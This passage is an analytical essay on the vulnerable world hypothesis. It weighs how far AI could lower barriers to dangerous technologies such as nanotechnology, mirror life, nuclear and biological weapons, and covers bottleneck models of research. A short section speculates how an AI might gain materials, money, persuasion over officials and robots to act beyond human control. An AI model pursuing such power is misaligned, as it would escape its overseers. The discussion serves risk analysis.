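Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. In one version, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses, and says he implicitly believed the friendly one for most of his life. The best argument for it is a historical one from his own 2025 postscript. Someone in 5000 BCE who imagined a future in which each person had a thousand times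 as much destructive power would have thought widespread destruction inevitable. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen answers that it would be foolish to take for granted that governance will improve quickly enough this time.

We cannot tell from physics alone which hypothesis is true, because the danger of a technology also depends on what defenses exist. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield comes first. Nielsen allows that some recipes might be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented. He also doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. A catastrophe would refute the friendly view,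 but it would not show that the catastrophe had been nearly inevitable.

### Objections from the record and from policy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he described widespread warnings that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, computer hacking and financial crashes. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

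Hanson also cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks. Sandberg had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

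This is good evidence against a steady rise in what lone attackers can achieve, but much weaker evidence against a black ball, because a chart of weapons drawn in 1930 would not have shown the atomic bomb coming. Sandberg's result also suggests that lethality and access have diverged because the most destructive weapons require money and many people. The historical record does not show whether AI can replace those people.

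Hanson also objected to basing policy on very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worried that such scenarios make bad policy in the same way. For every scenario that favours more government, someone can imagine another that favours less, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. He faulted Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the possible harms of stronger governance. He also thought that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggested studying the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example.

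Bostrom's paper partly answers sceptics who would rather wait until a particular danger is clear, by arguing that it may then be too late to respond. He points out that international agreements can take decades, that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and that the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

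The timing argument is a good reason not to count on preventing disaster at the last minute. Hanson's worry about the remedy remains, since people who would abuse a surveillance system built in advance could gain control of it before any ruinous technology appears. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and claims only to have found one reason for stronger governance, to be weighed against others.

### Whether people can look into the urn

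In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that drawing balls from an urn is a poor model of invention because engineers do not work at random. They develop, test and improve a technology in steps, and can usually explain each step in terms of technologies they already have. He concludes that people could draw a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, then mark the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them.

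The map would not need to be complete. Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car, which has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic knows roughly which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. Ćirković also finds Bostrom's phrase "technological development continues" ambiguous, since it could mean that people pursue every branch or that they continue while avoiding some.

Bostrom anticipated part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, or that elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. He also recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which makes sense only if people can tell them apart beforehand. Ćirković concedes in a note that this passage departs mildly from the random model. The two disagree mainly about how much foresight is possible,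 since foreseeing a ruinous technology would not make it impossible to invent.

Marking a branch as ruinous on a map would also tell other people where to look, a problem Bostrom describes in the story of Szilard. If understanding directs the search, as Nielsen argues, it helps people who want a black ball as well as those who want to avoid one. A map might make the world safer while only a few well-resourced laboratories could follow a dangerous branch, but more dangerous once many people could.

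### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology means building materials and machines with atomic precision. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", tiny devices that would position molecules so that they reacted exactly as intended. Drexler expected enormous benefits, but he also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth. Nobody has built an assembler, so the debate is a test of how well experts can judge a technology's dangers before anyone invents it.

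The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He had argued that their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to handle single atoms. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced a later exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his devices would position reactive molecules, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, also work without fingers.

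Smalley answered that if the assembler used something like enzymes, it would need water and could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. If it worked without water, he said, it would depend on chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler said that he had in mind small factories with computers and conveyors but no enzymes or living cells, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions might work reliably.

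The letters settled little. Smalley gave reasons to expect great difficulty but did not prove that every design must fail, and Drexler relied on theoretical analysis when only an experiment would have convinced Smalley. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among Drexler's other critics. Drexler told GiveWell that the criticisms rested on misunderstandings and that his proposal did not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

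Smalley feared that nanotechnology would lose public support because of frightening stories, including Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*. Drexler thought the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. He told Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament". His argument in Baum's article is an example of the kind of incentive behind Bostrom's Type 2a, in which the danger of a technology becomes a reason to build it first.

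Later writers brought in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They discuss molecular machines in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, and argue mainly from biology. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, so machines of this general kind are possible. Evolution can improve a design only through small changes that each help, and it builds mostly from proteins, whose shape depends on weak forces. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a much better designer could do more. Elsewhere in the supplement, they call the particular technologies in their book speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would come close to the limits set by physics.

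Algae show that self-copying molecular machines can exist, but they are much weaker evidence for machines made of tougher materials. Strong bonds can even be a problem, as titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, explained in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). A molecular-scale tool has to bond to whatever it carries, so placing a part would be like laying a brick by gluing it to one's hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing the hand away.

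titotal investigated what had become of the research. In the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a molecular factory from diamond-like materials. It hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. In one simulation, the more successful of two tools failed to leave its cargo in place four times out of five. The group later reported a simulation in which it always succeeded, which titotal found hard to believe.

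Only one experimental team joined the collaboration, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond, obtained a few poor images of the surface, and switched to silicon, where it had more success. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. In 1995 Drexler had predicted the technology for roughly 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed 2010 at the latest, but both dates passed without it. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research it would take at least sixty years, if it arrived at all.

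That estimate depends heavily on research continuing "at the current rate". If AI made all the necessary research ten times faster, sixty years would become six. titotal thought such a speed-up unlikely, because people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why an experiment had failed. He also noted that the AI he had used mostly helped with coding and paperwork, but that part of his case is long out of date. His point about slow experiments depends less on how clever the AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run some physical tests, but expect these to delay it very little.

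The commenter Veedrac objected that human researchers' failures are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Veedrac wanted an argument that would apply to any intelligence, such as a proof that the necessary reactions take too much energy. It is fair to ask for such an argument from someone who claims the technology is impossible, but titotal had not claimed that. His history of the technology is evidence that it is hard to develop and that enthusiasts have repeatedly underestimated the difficulty.

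The dispute also bears on Ćirković's proposal to map future technologies by working out what known physics allows. He cites Drexler as a pioneer of this method. Molecular nanotechnology has been studied this way more than most imagined technologies, yet specialists still disagree about whether anyone could build it.

### Mirror life

Nielsen offers mirror bacteria as a plausible recipe for ruin. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life generally uses only one of the two. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms in which every molecule would have the opposite form. Some scientists believe ordinary immune defences would fail to recognise them, and that they could then spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction.

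Until recently, researchers were pursuing some basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. In 2024 many of them published a warning in *Science* that explained the dangers, and publicly gave up the work. If they had continued, unaware of the dangers, and caused a disaster, it would have been an example of Bostrom's Type 0. The danger would fall under Type 1 only if mirror organisms became easy enough to make for people who wanted to cause such a disaster.

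The warning is the best example so far of people recognising a possible black ball before drawing it. It supports Ćirković's view that scientists can foresee some dangers, and it counts against the simple urn model, in which nobody can know a ball's colour before drawing it. It is also a partial exception to von Neumann's claim that nobody can hold back just one branch of technology, though two years is too short to show that the restraint will last.

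The mirror life researchers had advantages that Szilard lacks in Bostrom's story. They could explain the danger openly because an ordinary reader could not use the explanation to do harm. According to Nielsen, work on mirror life still takes considerable expertise and resources, so agreement among a fairly small number of specialists provides considerable protection. If superintelligent AI reduced those requirements as much as he expects, the restraint of today's specialists would protect people much less.

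## Intelligence, knowledge, practical skill and materials

How much AI would lower the barriers to mirror life, or to any other dangerous technology, depends on what those barriers are. People often use "capability" for four different things. The first is the ability to reason. The second is recorded knowledge, such as papers, manuals and data. The third is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The fourth is control of materials and facilities, including the money to pay for them and permission to use them.

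Making the mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines takes intelligence, knowledge, practical skill and materials. The German company Zeiss makes them so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. In an essay that Asia Times republished in 2026, the economist Noah Smith argues that if anyone could write the method down, China would have hacked Zeiss and stolen it, and if a few former employees could explain it, China would have paid them millions. He concludes that each employee knows different tricks, often without noticing them, and that the full method exists only in the organisation as a whole. But a lack of the right equipment might also explain why so few companies can match the mirrors, so the example doesn't show how much of the barrier is skill.

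More of one ingredient can sometimes make up for a lack of another. Reasoning can replace recorded knowledge when the answer follows from what the reasoner already knows. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. Recorded knowledge can also replace reasoning, as when a cook follows a good recipe without understanding why the sauce thickens. It can replace practical skill only if someone has managed to write the skill down. Materials are the hardest to replace. A better design may use less of a scarce metal, but if it still requires some, reasoning can't replace it. Money can pay for equipment and for people with the knowledge and skill, though those people may still work badly together.

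How much tacit knowledge AI could supply depends on why nobody has written it down. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, in a definition that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, describe it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describe three kinds that other researchers have distinguished:

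- "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't.
- "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skill.
- "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a group of people who work together.

An AI system that could question experts and combine scattered records might capture much of the weak tacit knowledge. People would still need to practice the physical skills or have a robot perform them.

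Smith thinks AI could also capture communal knowledge. A company might give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, fill its plant with sensors, and have AI suggest many small changes to the process. The company would keep the ones that worked. He expects this to depend more on handling large amounts of data quickly than on intelligence. The method also requires a working plant and staff willing to wear the equipment, so it would help established organisations long before it helped outsiders.

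### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that intelligence alone achieves little. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They object to ranking animals, people and future AI on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species, and that AI's effects depend on power, "the ability to modify one's environment". On their account, a highly capable AI system can have little power.

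Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is that human power has grown enormously through technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they write that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, not because of biology. They doubt that someone brought here from the prehistoric savanna could forecast an election. Modern forecasters can because they have polls, statistical methods and training. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that much of people's ability to solve problems lies in institutions, the rules and organisations that coordinate people and allow projects too large or too long for any individual.

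Narayanan and Kapoor infer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them. If they are right, a large gain in capability might bring only a small gain in power until tools and institutions catch up, and danger could level off as capability rises.

This is more reassuring about an AI acting on its own than about people who misuse one, because a person already has hands, a bank account and a place in society. If better tools increase human abilities, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, they also increase the abilities of people who want to do harm. The gain would probably be largest for a government that has laboratories and materials but too few good scientists, and smallest for a lone person who has none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor base their views on safety mainly on the claim that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem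 of giving it human values, rather than on the slow spread of technology.

The usual reply is that intelligence produced the tools. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that humans control their environment on a scale no other species has matched, and gives Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. He thinks something about human minds is central to this, though he adds that people use their abilities within a culture and technology they inherit. He also argues that intelligence could far exceed the human level, because the brain is limited in its number of cells, energy supply and signal speed.

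*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defends the idea of a scale of intelligence. It borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proved" no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake could count as larger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

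The joke is a good answer to the claim that "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't show how much power a superintelligence would have. A chimpanzee could do nothing with a library, which suggests that intelligence matters. But people have become vastly more powerful over history without any comparable change in their brains, which suggests that tools and institutions matter too. Both are true if intelligence, tools and institutions multiply one another's effects. Extra intelligence would then be most useful to whoever already has the tools and institutions, and an AI without them would need a way to get them.

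### How an AI might get what it lacks

The simplest way for an AI to get materials and practical skill is trade. If it could earn money, it could buy equipment and pay people to do whatever it could not do itself. But sellers can refuse, and governments can require licences for dangerous goods, so money would be least useful for getting closely guarded goods.

Persuasion might overcome some of these refusals. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to influence officials and get past regulations that slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought human forecasters, especially teams with simple software, were already close to the limit of how well events can be predicted, given the role of chance. The AI Futures Project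 replied that the best human performance has repeatedly proved not to be the limit.

Later results favour the reply, though not decisively. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People who donate to a good cause may not feel they are acting against their interests, so this result does not quite contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion. On forecasting, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. The prediction about forecasting therefore still holds for teams, but only just.

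Robots would let an AI act without human help. Smith notes that people can build more data centres and robots by reinvesting what they earn, but don't know how to raise birth rates much. The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories is harder than putting AI into offices, but doesn't think the difficulty is insurmountable.

An early example is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, writes that such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need. But people built AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. These staff supplied skill that users would otherwise have needed, and they could notice a dangerous request and refuse it. Turner also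 writes that the published study doesn't establish that novices could do dangerous work with such a system.

Narayanan expects people to remain necessary even if AI can complete every task anyone can specify. In a later note, he argues that work also includes the parts between tasks, which are essential but hard to describe formally. He welcomes this because it gives people chances to oversee the whole process. Whether their involvement would protect against misuse depends on who they are, because a hired technician might raise the alarm but members of a terrorist group would not.

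### Learning from the world

An AI with access to every published paper would still lack knowledge that nobody has yet discovered. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this would hold back even a data centre full of AI systems improving one another. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed thinks such systems would get better at their own tests but not at most of what the tests are meant to measure.

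Reed's reason is that skill requires practice on real problems. Programming is an exception because the internet holds an enormous amount of actual programming work, while for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI could try to practise on simulations, but someone would have to know the task well enough to simulate it. In commerce, some of the necessary facts do not exist until customers make their choices.

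Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to make a similar point. AlphaZero mastered its games in hours because it could play as fast as its computers allowed. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads and, for safety, could expand the driving only gradually. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It infers that the delay came from machines learning less from each experience than people do, and it expects machines to get better at this.

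Reed's partial answer is that learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. But some AI systems are already in constant contact with the world. The AI Futures Project mentions ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day as a source an efficient learner could draw on. It would learn a lot about people from them but much less about an untested material or organism, since most of the conversations don't record experimental results.

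Reed's argument therefore applies mainly to faster invention, since new physical technologies have to be tried out. It applies much less to wider access, where people have already done the slow learning and the AI only has to pass it on. It also applies less to mathematics and much of computing, where a machine can check an answer without a physical experiment.

Smith wrote his essay partly to explain why daily life had changed so little. An AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and Smith thought machines were undeniably becoming smarter than people. But he saw the same commutes and jobs, no significant disruption to employment, and healthy but unremarkable productivity growth.

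Smith discusses several explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other sources of friction. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less the rounder the ball already is. Clifford Sosin argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but does not produce new facts. Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds. He still expects large gains from AI, because people can run many copies of it and it may find patterns too complicated for any human to grasp.

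These explanations fit the same observation, but large changes may only be late if friction is the cause, whereas they may never come if intelligence has diminishing returns. Smith's observation is good evidence that capability does not transform a society by itself, but weak evidence about rare misuse. Economic figures are a poor guide to the danger of weapons because a single successful group could do enormous harm without having had any visible effect on productivity beforehand.

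Some things that slow the spread of AI would not slow an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals, courts and other institutions that adopt new methods cautiously because mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine the pace of adoption, noting that many doctors started consulting chatbots without waiting for their hospitals' approval. Someone planning a crime would have even less reason to wait for approval, but would still need skill and materials.

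### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology held back by the need for materials and industry. A country that wants them needs enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, a great deal of money and an organisation able to manage a huge construction project. Dennis lists all of these, along with scientists and specialists, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, and calls the list incomplete. An AI could do some of the specialists' thinking but could not replace the processing plants.

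Practical skill also mattered more than the first designers of the atomic bomb expected. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, included some of the best scientists in the world, but they thought at first that the difficulty lay in producing the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

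MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this history and designers' recollections to argue that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, people would in an important but qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. The documents would survive, but anyone who resumed the work would have to rediscover some of what the designers knew. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on this idea. He treats a weapons programme as a network of materials, skills and institutions, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling the whole network.

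The argument complicates the urn picture, in which people cannot undo an invention. It also suggests a less obvious danger from AI, which is that systems that learned the judgement of experienced designers might preserve it after the designers retired. But a new programme would still need the materials and plants, so whether the skill survived would mostly affect how long the programme took.

### Biological weapons programmes

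Wealthy states found biological weapons surprisingly difficult to develop, given that these weapons seem to need less industry than nuclear ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, studied the American and Soviet programmes through archives and interviews with scientists who had worked in them. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. She attributes success to intangible factors. Her 2014 book of the same name devotes much of its space to organisation and management. Its chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and its chapter on the Soviet programme "failed integration".

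According to the book, the greatest barrier is lack of access to specialised knowledge. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and behave unpredictably, so written instructions leave more to the judgement of the people following them. Organisations can also waste the expertise they have by keeping specialists apart or losing experienced staff. Giving an organisation more intelligent scientists, or a more intelligent AI, would not necessarily solve this.

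"Failure" here means falling short of what the sponsors expected. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shows that programmes rarely met those expectations, however much they spent, but a weapon that disappointed a superpower could still cause a disaster if a terrorist group used it. The history is strong evidence that money and published science are not enough to produce a dependable weapon, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be to cause any serious harm.

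The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a non-state group. It had ample money and several members with scientific training, and in the early 1990s it tried to develop both biological and chemical weapons. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security. The group's biological attacks caused no known deaths. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least a dozen people and injured many more, though it fell far short of the mass killing the group intended. The group did much worse with biological weapons than with chemical ones despite having the same people and funds, so describing it as having a single level of "capability" would be misleading. One group's record is also not enough to show how often others would fail.

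### How much protection inexperience provides

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues disputed the reassurance that many people take from this history. Drawing on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, the SecureBio scientists concluded that a lack of such experience is weak protection against the misuse of biology. They say that people who treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier are combining basic laboratory skills, which are relatively easy to acquire, with expert judgement, which is harder to acquire and which they agree is a real obstacle for novices. They argue from experience and do not test what untrained people can do.

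Abi Olvera takes the opposing view in *Tacit Knowledge*, an article for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. She argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, not by reading, and also points to muscle memory and to what experienced workers learn through their senses. If she is right, a chatbot with all the information on the internet would still leave out much of what a novice needs.

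The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied organisations trying to complete a weapon, while Jia and colleagues consider an individual who has never worked in a laboratory. Large programmes could fail even if basic skills are easy to learn. The substantive disagreement is about how much a harmful project depends on skills that take years to acquire.

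Trials with harmless tasks could settle some of this if researchers recorded where novices failed as well as how often. If novices with accurate instructions but no mentor still failed at routine work after reasonable practice, Olvera's view would gain support. If they soon mastered the routine work and got stuck only when something unexpected happened, Jia and colleagues would be right about basic skills, and expert judgement would be the remaining barrier.

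Such a comparison works only if the advice is accurate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that chatbots in a 2025 laboratory trial had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only possible reason the novices failed. If better advice raised their success rate, it would show that they had lacked knowledge that AI can supply. If it made little difference, a lack of practical skill would be the more likely explanation.

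The problems of management and secrecy that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes take years to develop, so no short trial can reproduce them. Evidence about them has to come from comparing past programmes, especially ones with similar expertise but different organisation. There are few such programmes, and secrecy hides some of the failures and perhaps some of the successes.

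## How bottlenecks limit what smarter research can achieve

The American and Soviet biological weapons programmes employed many able scientists but still fell short of their sponsors' expectations. To explain this, economists would look for a bottleneck, a necessary step that limits the whole process however much the other steps improve. Bottlenecks also matter to the claim that AI will speed up invention, because they determine how much faster research would go if the researchers, human or artificial, became much cleverer.

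### Returns to intelligence

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption this argument depends on most, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

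If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so nobody could tell from one round of self-improvement which series was under way.

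Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle to machines improving themselves this way, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He notes that a fairly small difference in ability seems to separate Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, from someone who invents nothing important. He also warns that the argument could fail if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale.

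An explosion in intelligence would not automatically produce an explosion in other abilities. Chalmers lists doing science, bringing about world peace and creating weapons among the abilities that make people care about this question. Most of these abilities do not improve themselves, so they would explode only if they rose along with one that does, such as programming. Chalmers treats whether that would happen as a separate question for each ability. At minimum, he requires that enough of the self-improving ability will produce any desired level of the other ability. A bottleneck can break that link by limiting how far the other ability can rise.

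Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron released there led on average to 1.0006 more, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have died out if the average had been below one. Yudkowsky called the outcome for AI a fizzle if the return was below one, a combustion if it was slightly above one, and an explosion if it was far above one.

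The case for a fizzle is that many computing problems take exponentially more work for each steady gain in performance. The world economy supports the case for combustion, since it is full of clever people reinvesting what they discover and has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, mainly because there is no sign that evolution needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He adds that people think with brains that evolved for other purposes, which suggests plenty of room for better designs.

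This evidence is about how hard it is to make better minds, not how quickly better minds would get results in a laboratory. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI learns to predict the structures of proteins and soon afterwards has its own molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become good enough at predicting protein structures to win its creators a Nobel Prize, but no such factories have followed. AlphaFold doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a general superintelligence that could also carry out all the later steps, but it does show how much work can remain after a well-known scientific problem is solved.

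In October 2024 Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggested a more modest way to think about the problem. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour or land, meaning the extra output from a little more of one input with everything else held fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and listed five things that might run short:

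- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a far more intelligent forecaster would do only slightly better.
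- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trial rules and people's habits all slow the use of new technology.
- **Physical laws.** Computation, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits in time, for instance by finding laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) objects that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws are tighter constraints than he supposes, so progress will be slower. This objection matters a great deal for medicine, but it is less reassuring about secret weapons programmes, because a government can exempt them from many rules, though not from the other four limits.

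### A formula for research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) turned Amodei's phrase into a mathematical model. Jones treats research as a large set of tasks. People do some of them, and machines, which include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do the rest. Whoever runs the research divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI then depends on what share of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

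θ (theta) represents the strength of the bottlenecks and determines how the tasks are averaged. When θ is 1, the average is the ordinary one, and strong performance on one task makes up for weak performance on another. When θ is −1, the average is the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the weakest tasks. The ordinary average of 1 and 1,000,000 is about 500,000, but their harmonic mean is just under 2. As θ falls further, the average approaches the smallest number.

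When the steps of a project follow one another, the total time is the sum of the times for each step, so the project's overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its steps. Even if one step took no time, the others would still have to be finished.

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in official statistics, so Jones often assumes that machines account for the other third. If θ is −1 and the manager has divided the budget well, the machine tasks also take up a third of the project's time. If the machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, that third would disappear, making the project 1.5 times as fast. The manager could also move the machines' third of the budget to the human tasks, making those 1.5 times as fast. Together, these gains would make progress only 2.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5).

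Even that overstates what AI can do, because the machine third also includes buildings, materials and equipment that no computer can replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, perfecting it frees a sixth of the time and money, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.44.

The ceiling rises when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Let ρ (rho) be the share of current human tasks that people keep. With infinitely good machines, only those tasks take any time or money, and together they come to 2ρ/3. The ceiling on the speed-up is therefore (2ρ/3)^−2. The table's last column gives this ceiling, and the other two give the effects of less extreme machines. Those two columns are also based on the assumption Jones uses in his examples, that machines did half of all tasks at the start.

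| Human tasks AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 22.5 | 225 | No ceiling |

### Two curves from one formula

The top row offers sceptics some support. If AI takes over no human tasks, making machines ten times as productive speeds up research by 70%. A further tenfold increase adds only about another 20%, and even infinite improvement after that adds little.

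The last column supports the alarmed view. Automating the first quarter of human tasks raises the ceiling from 2.25 to 4, the second quarter raises it to 9 and the third to 36. Each quarter adds more than the last, and at full automation there is no ceiling, so progress rises in direct proportion to the productivity of the machines. But full automation by machines no better than today's would multiply progress by only 2.25, which is also the most that better machines could achieve without further automation.

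The right curve depends on how the automated share grows as AI becomes more capable. If each equal gain in capability automated another tenth of human tasks, research would speed up by more each time. But if the last 30% of tasks were physical work that AI could not do, the ceiling would rise steeply to 25 and then stop, no matter how much more intelligent the systems became. A forecaster who saw only the steep rise would probably predict an explosion.

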